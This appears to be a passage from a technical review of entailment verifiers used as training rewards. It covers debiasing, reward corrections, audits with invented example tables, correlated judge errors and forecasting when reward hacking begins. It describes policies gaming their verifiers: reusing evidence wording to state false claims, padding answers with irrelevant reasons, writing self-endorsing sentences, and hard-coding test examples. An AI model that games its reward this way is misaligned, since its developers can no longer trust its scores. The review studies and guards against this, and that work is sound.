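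Given wrong suggestions, the repaired model's accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 37.0% after ordinary training. Without suggestions, its accuracy was 68.2%, up from 65.8%. Wrong suggestions therefore still lowered the repaired model's accuracy by 23 points. The experiment concerns diagnosis rather than entailment, and its 8-billion-parameter model is much smaller than frontier models. There is little published evidence on how such repairs affect the large prompted models that now often serve as verifiers.

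### Repairs that do not carry over

A repair for one cue may do nothing for another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against claim-only cues, its accuracy on hard MultiNLI pairs rose by 1.7 points, but its HANS score fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. The drop is weak evidence that removing one shortcut strengthens another, because HANS scores vary by about two points between runs. Training against both kinds of cue at once improved both scores. The collapse with the larger weak learner shows more clearly that a repair can create a new error.

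Gains on a template-based test can be especially misleading. In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) added 500 artificial pairs, modeled on the negation stress test, to an older network's training data. On pairs where the negation cue gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 39% to 66% in the stress test but stayed at 46% in ordinary MultiNLI data. Adding 50,000 artificial pairs raised the MultiNLI figure only to 47%.

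Changing the model worked better. The researchers trained a second network that ignores word order, and removed from the main network's output whatever the second one could also produce. Accuracy on the ordinary pairs rose to 56%, but accuracy on MultiNLI as a whole fell by 1.4 points.

HANS is also template-based. Korakakis and colleagues found that product of experts raised BERT's score on HANS by seven points but lowered its score on the stress tests by one. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same method on RoBERTa, which then scored 78% on HANS but only 27% to 32% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, where guessing gives 33%.

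Some cues in the dataset need no repair because the model doesn't use them. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten cues they found in MultiNLI and that RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it was among the cues most strongly linked to a label.

### Does a debiased verifier make a better reward?

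No published work appears to have trained the same policy twice, once with a debiased entailment verifier as the reward and once with an ordinary one. Such a comparison would need several verifiers of each kind, because two BERT models that differ only in their random seed can disagree widely about false claims whose words all appear in the evidence. Human readers, or a held-out verifier that doesn't rely on the shortcut, would also need to judge the policy's answers.

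The closest evidence comes from Arunkumar V's access-rule task, where a program can calculate the true reward. A policy that started at 0.73 reached an average of 0.87 after training against the exact verifier. Training against a verifier with an outdated rule book worked about as well (0.88 and 0.84 in two runs). This verifier scored the final answers far too low, but it usually ranked the better of two answers higher. A verifier that could not detect irrelevant reasons often scored the worse answer higher, and the policy trained against it learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant reasons, ending at 0.67 and 0.64.

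None of the verifiers in these experiments judged entailment, but by analogy, debiasing should help to the extent that it stops the verifier from preferring worse answers that the policy can write. Raising or lowering all the scores together would matter much less. In the experiments, verifiers that overrated answers did more harm, relative to how often they ranked answers wrongly, than those that underrated them. A second set of runs showed a difference in the same direction, but its size was uncertain.

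### Correcting the score

A developer can also leave the verifier unchanged and debias its score. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a policy's reasoning for how much it raises the probability of the reference answer, compared with no reasoning, and clips the reward to between 0 and 1. The paper reports that this made training more stable. A developer could similarly take the verifier's score for a claim with the evidence and subtract its score for the claim alone.

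This subtraction would not remove a cue exactly. In the earlier example, a wording adds 0.5 to the verifier's internal score, before the conversion to a probability. If a well-supported claim gets 0.88 with the evidence and 0.27 without it, adding the cue raises those scores to 0.92 and 0.38. The corrected reward falls from 0.61 to about 0.55, so the policy would now avoid the wording. Subtracting the internal scores instead would cancel the cue completely in this example, but in real verifiers the effects of cues are not exactly additive.

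The correction would also penalize familiar facts. If a verifier scores a claim 0.90 from memory, the evidence can add at most 0.10. This would give the policy an incentive to leave out well-known facts even when the answer needs them.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct rewards for the verifier's error rates. The usual correction of this type is

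corrected reward = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

where r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and ρ₁ is the share of right answers that it rejects. On average, right answers then earn 1 and wrong ones 0.

A shortcut breaks the assumption that errors are equally likely for all wrong answers. Suppose ρ₀ is 0.05 and ρ₁ is 0.10, but the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong answers that contain a certain cue. Even after the correction, those answers would receive an average reward of (0.60 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.65.

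### The error that remains

Debiasing that weakens a cue without removing it may only delay the cue's spread. In the earlier calculation, a bonus of 0.4 raised a feature from 1% of answers to 36% with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1. If debiasing halves the bonus, the feature rises to only 7%. But if the developer then halves β to let the policy learn more, the feature rises to 36%, as before. Under best-of-n selection, halving the bonus may not help at all, because only the ranking of the answers matters.

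Debiasing the verifier also doesn't prevent copying or claims that are true and supported but useless, because even a perfect verifier would reward both. Methods such as Authored-Sentence Credit change what earns credit rather than debiasing the verifier.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a related case in which a policy learned to split claims into parts for a verifier to check. When the verifier's feedback was the only reward, the policy split claims more coarsely and its results generalized less well. The best overall results came from starting with supervised training and then using a reward with several terms.

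## Checking a verifier against the policy it trains

To tell whether a policy is improving or exploiting its verifier, the developer needs a judge that had no part in the reward to check the sentences the policy has begun to write. Neither a rising reward nor a good score on a challenge set distinguishes the two, and a high support rate, as in the runs of Ji and colleagues, is at most a warning sign.

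### Credits that other judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three other models judge the policy's answers throughout four training runs. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered medical or science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The verifier, a prompted language model, marked each item as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. Two runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and two used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the policy's answers to 300 test questions by the same rubrics.

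An item is newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The measure is then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

If the verifier newly credits 20 items of equal weight and all three judges reject eight of them, the rate is 40%.

| | GPT-4o-mini as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
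|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medical / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy, best / final | 0.293 / 0.277 | 0.319 / 0.316 |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak verifier reached its highest score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation, roughly 25 points from a starting rate of about 39%.

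The rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a verifier that errs at random produces false new credits even if the policy never changes. Suppose the answers meet 40% of the items, and at each checkpoint the verifier wrongly credits 10% of the unmet items and misses 7% of the met ones. About two thirds of the new credits would then be false. The rate can also rise because real improvement slows, which leaves noise as a larger share of the new credits. Exploitation is the better explanation here because the weak verifier's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, and the HealthBench score fell.

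The panel is also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with experts' labels for about 3,200 rubric items in each subject. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the credits given by the strong verifier, but some of those rejections may therefore be mistakes.

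These verifiers are prompted language models that grade with rubrics. A developer can compute the same kind of rate for an entailment classifier, but these percentages can't be used to estimate it.

A panel using the same rubric also cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the original model's answer on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.1 points higher for completeness but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The equivalent check for a support rate is to have readers compare whole answers as well as single claims.

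Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. A shrinking gap suggests that the policy has learned the rubric's criteria. The gap followed the panel's reward closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward instead peaked at or near the end of every run. For an entailment reward, the developer could replace the rubric with an instruction to state only what the evidence supports, but this version is untested.

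### A medical agent with few signs of hacking

An NLI reward need not lead to visible hacking. Chen and colleagues, who trained the medical agent MedAgent-R1, checked whether it had exploited its entailment classifier by searching for its intended answer so that the results would support it, using vague wording, or copying from the evidence.

| Suspected behaviour | Measure | MedAgent-R1 | Comparison |
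|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the answer | Similarity of query and answer | 0.41 | 0.38 before reinforcement learning |
| Vague wording | Medical terms per sentence | 2.3 | 2.1 for a policy rewarded only for correct answers |
| Copying | ROUGE-L overlap with the evidence | 0.34 | 0.31 before reinforcement learning |

ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three differences are small, and the second is in the harmless direction.

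The classifier made errors that the policy could exploit. On 200 labelled pairs it missed about 16% of the unsupported claims, and its training data included MultiNLI, along with that dataset's cues. But when claims were judged by GPT-5.5, which played no part in training, the share without a supporting citation fell from 16.5% before reinforcement learning to 4.7% after it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the final figure was 5.2%. Two physicians checked 300 claims and also found far fewer unsupported ones from MedAgent-R1 than from the policy rewarded only for correct answers.

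The agent also relied on its evidence. When Chen and colleagues replaced its search results with results for other questions, its accuracy fell by 17 points, while the accuracy of the policy rewarded only for correct answers fell by five. A strong KL penalty cannot explain the good behaviour, since the coefficient was 0.001, the same as in the runs where Ji and colleagues' agent stopped searching.

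The three measures could still miss a lot. A claim that drops "not" or "only in adults" keeps its medical terms and nearly all of its overlap with the source. The test for vague wording compares the agent with another trained policy, so it doesn't show whether the agent became vaguer than it was before training. When the researchers doubled the weight of the faithfulness reward, they saw hedging and a one-point drop in accuracy, so the reward did create an incentive to hedge. They acknowledge that an NLI reward may fail to detect missing caveats and misleading emphasis. Large-scale omission is unlikely, though, because the answers' agreement with physicians' lists of key facts rose from 65 to 83 on a 100-point scale that counts missing facts as errors.

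### An audit in numbers

The two studies suggest a procedure for an entailment reward:

1. Before training, sample two sets of answers from the starting policy to the same few hundred prompts. Treat the second set as a later checkpoint, to see how much changes by chance.
2. At each checkpoint, sample new answers and split them into claims.
3. Record the claims' word overlap with the evidence, the length of the answers, the share of sentences with a negation word, and the claim-only score. This last figure is the average entailment probability that the verifier gives the claims without any evidence.
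4. Pick out the new claims, those with no equivalent in the previous answer to the same prompt.
5. Have people check 200 of the new claims that the verifier accepts. Mix in some that it rejects, so that the readers cannot guess the verdict and the developer can also see which true claims earn too little.

The false-acceptance rate here is the share of newly accepted claims that people find unsupported. The numbers in the next two tables are invented.

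| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims that the verifier accepts | 64% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Word overlap with the evidence | 62% | 66% | 71% | 79% | 86% |
| Words per answer | 85 | 84 | 86 | 83 | 85 |
| Sentences with a negation word | 12% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Claim-only score | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Unsupported, out of 200 newly accepted claims | 5 | 7 | 21 | 49 | 88 |
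| False-acceptance rate | 2.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 24.5% | 44% |
| Newly accepted claims that a second verifier rejects | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 7% |

The claim-only score is steady, so the policy is unlikely to be exploiting a claim-only cue. Answer length is also steady, which rules out shorter answers as the explanation. Rising overlap and fewer negations could mean that the policy copies accurately or that it reuses the source's words to say something false, and only the labels can distinguish the two. With 200 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the false-acceptance rate is about 1% to 6% at step 0 and 7% to 16% at step 200. The audit therefore detects the problem by step 200, while the reward is still rising.

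This verifier could have had a test accuracy of 95%. Suppose its test set contained 1,000 claims, of which 500 were supported, 480 were unsupported in ordinary ways, and 20 reversed the meaning of the evidence while reusing its words. If the verifier accepts 96% of the supported claims, 2.5% of the ordinary unsupported claims and 90% of the reversed claims, it makes 20 + 12 + 18 = 50 errors. The next table shows how the policy's new claims would have to change to produce the audit's results.

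| Step | Supported | Ordinary unsupported | Reversed | Verifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 34% | 1% | 96% |
| 100 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 95% |
| 200 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 89% |
| 300 | 64% | 14% | 22% | 77% |
| 400 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 60% |

At step 400, the verifier accepts 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.025 + 0.42 × 0.90 = 86% of the new claims. The last two terms are false acceptances, which make up 38% of all new claims and 38/86 = 44% of the accepted ones. The verifier's error rate on each kind of claim did not change. Training first replaced ordinary unsupported claims with supported ones, which was a real improvement, and then with reversed ones.

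### Judges that share a blind spot

The second verifier in the audit would have detected almost none of the increase in false claims. Within each kind of claim, its errors are independent of the first verifier's, but it has the same three error rates, so it too accepts 90% of the reversed claims. Its rejection rate rises from 5% to 7%, while the share of claims that should be rejected climbs to 44%. A held-out verifier is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the training verifier's. A second BERT trained on MultiNLI would be a poor choice, since none of the 100 that McCoy and colleagues trained rejected more than 4% of the false passive claims in HANS.

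Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

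Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that pick the better of two answers. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent judges. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a panel of three leading models from three companies, so its unanimous verdicts may be weaker evidence than three independent votes. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with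 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number measures only independence, so choosing judges also requires checking their accuracy.

Quite different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. The study could not separate several possible explanations, including a literal reading of scope and negation.

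The closest evidence for entailment comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). They pre-trained five T5 models from different random seeds, trained each on Adversarial NLI, and rewarded a summarization policy with the five models' average score. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, as they did with any single model, and averaging helped only slightly. As with the short answers in Ji and colleagues' runs, the goal may have been incomplete, which adding verifiers would not fix.

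On two other tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a prompted model not trained on those data. They found more reward hacking with the prompted model. A held-out verifier should therefore differ in training data as well as in size or seed. Even then, it can overstate the gains. Pham and colleagues' judge model, for example, showed larger gains than human readers did.

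Averaging different verifiers in the reward may only delay the policy's exploitation of them. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics and rewarded it with the log probability that an evaluator would call its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write sentences such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four evaluators from different model families smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still declined.

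Giving the evaluator a few trusted answers worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer for 1% of the training prompts, accuracy slipped only slightly, and at 10% it stayed stable. The logarithm's heavy penalty for confident rejections probably helped. With a support rate, an answer can lose at most 1, so that small a share of prompts might not be enough. The equivalent for entailment would be prompts where people have already listed what the evidence supports, and nobody appears to have tried this.

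### Forecasting hacking before training

An audit detects exploitation after it has begun. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict it before a run starts. They define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers are hacks. Their policies solve programming problems with a planted loophole. In one version the policy can write its own tests, and in the other it can earn full reward by hard-coding the examples given in the problem.

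For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, without modeling the network itself. It learns from ten complete runs of a small model how a reward for one outcome on one problem changes these probabilities on all the others. It then simulates a planned run 100 times, starting from the rates at which the new, untrained policy hacks or succeeds.

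The simulator predicted the median onset of hacking for eight planned ways of training a larger model, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each plan had an average error of 23.5%. In one of the eight cases both errors were zero, probably because hacking never reached half of the answers. Without that case, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. Its predictions also ranked the plans well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders for the training problems, and in real runs these delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

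The starting rate of hacking did not determine when the onset occurred, since some policies that hacked more at first reached it later. Sampling more answers per problem and presenting easy problems first each made the onset earlier. The amplification formula also depends on more than the starting rate, so at least the broad pattern of these findings is likely to hold for entailment verifiers.

The simulator itself is harder to transfer. In the coding tasks, a program labels every answer as a hack or not, and ten reference runs produce roughly 600,000 answers. Nobody could check that many claims against their evidence by hand, and a model accurate enough to do it would be a better verifier than the one in the reward. A threshold of hacks in half of all answers is also too high for a medical summarizer. However, a program can measure copied text, answer length and refusals without judging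 whether claims are true. A developer could train a small policy against the verifier a few times, fit the simulator to those behaviours, and forecast when a larger policy would begin to copy or refuse.
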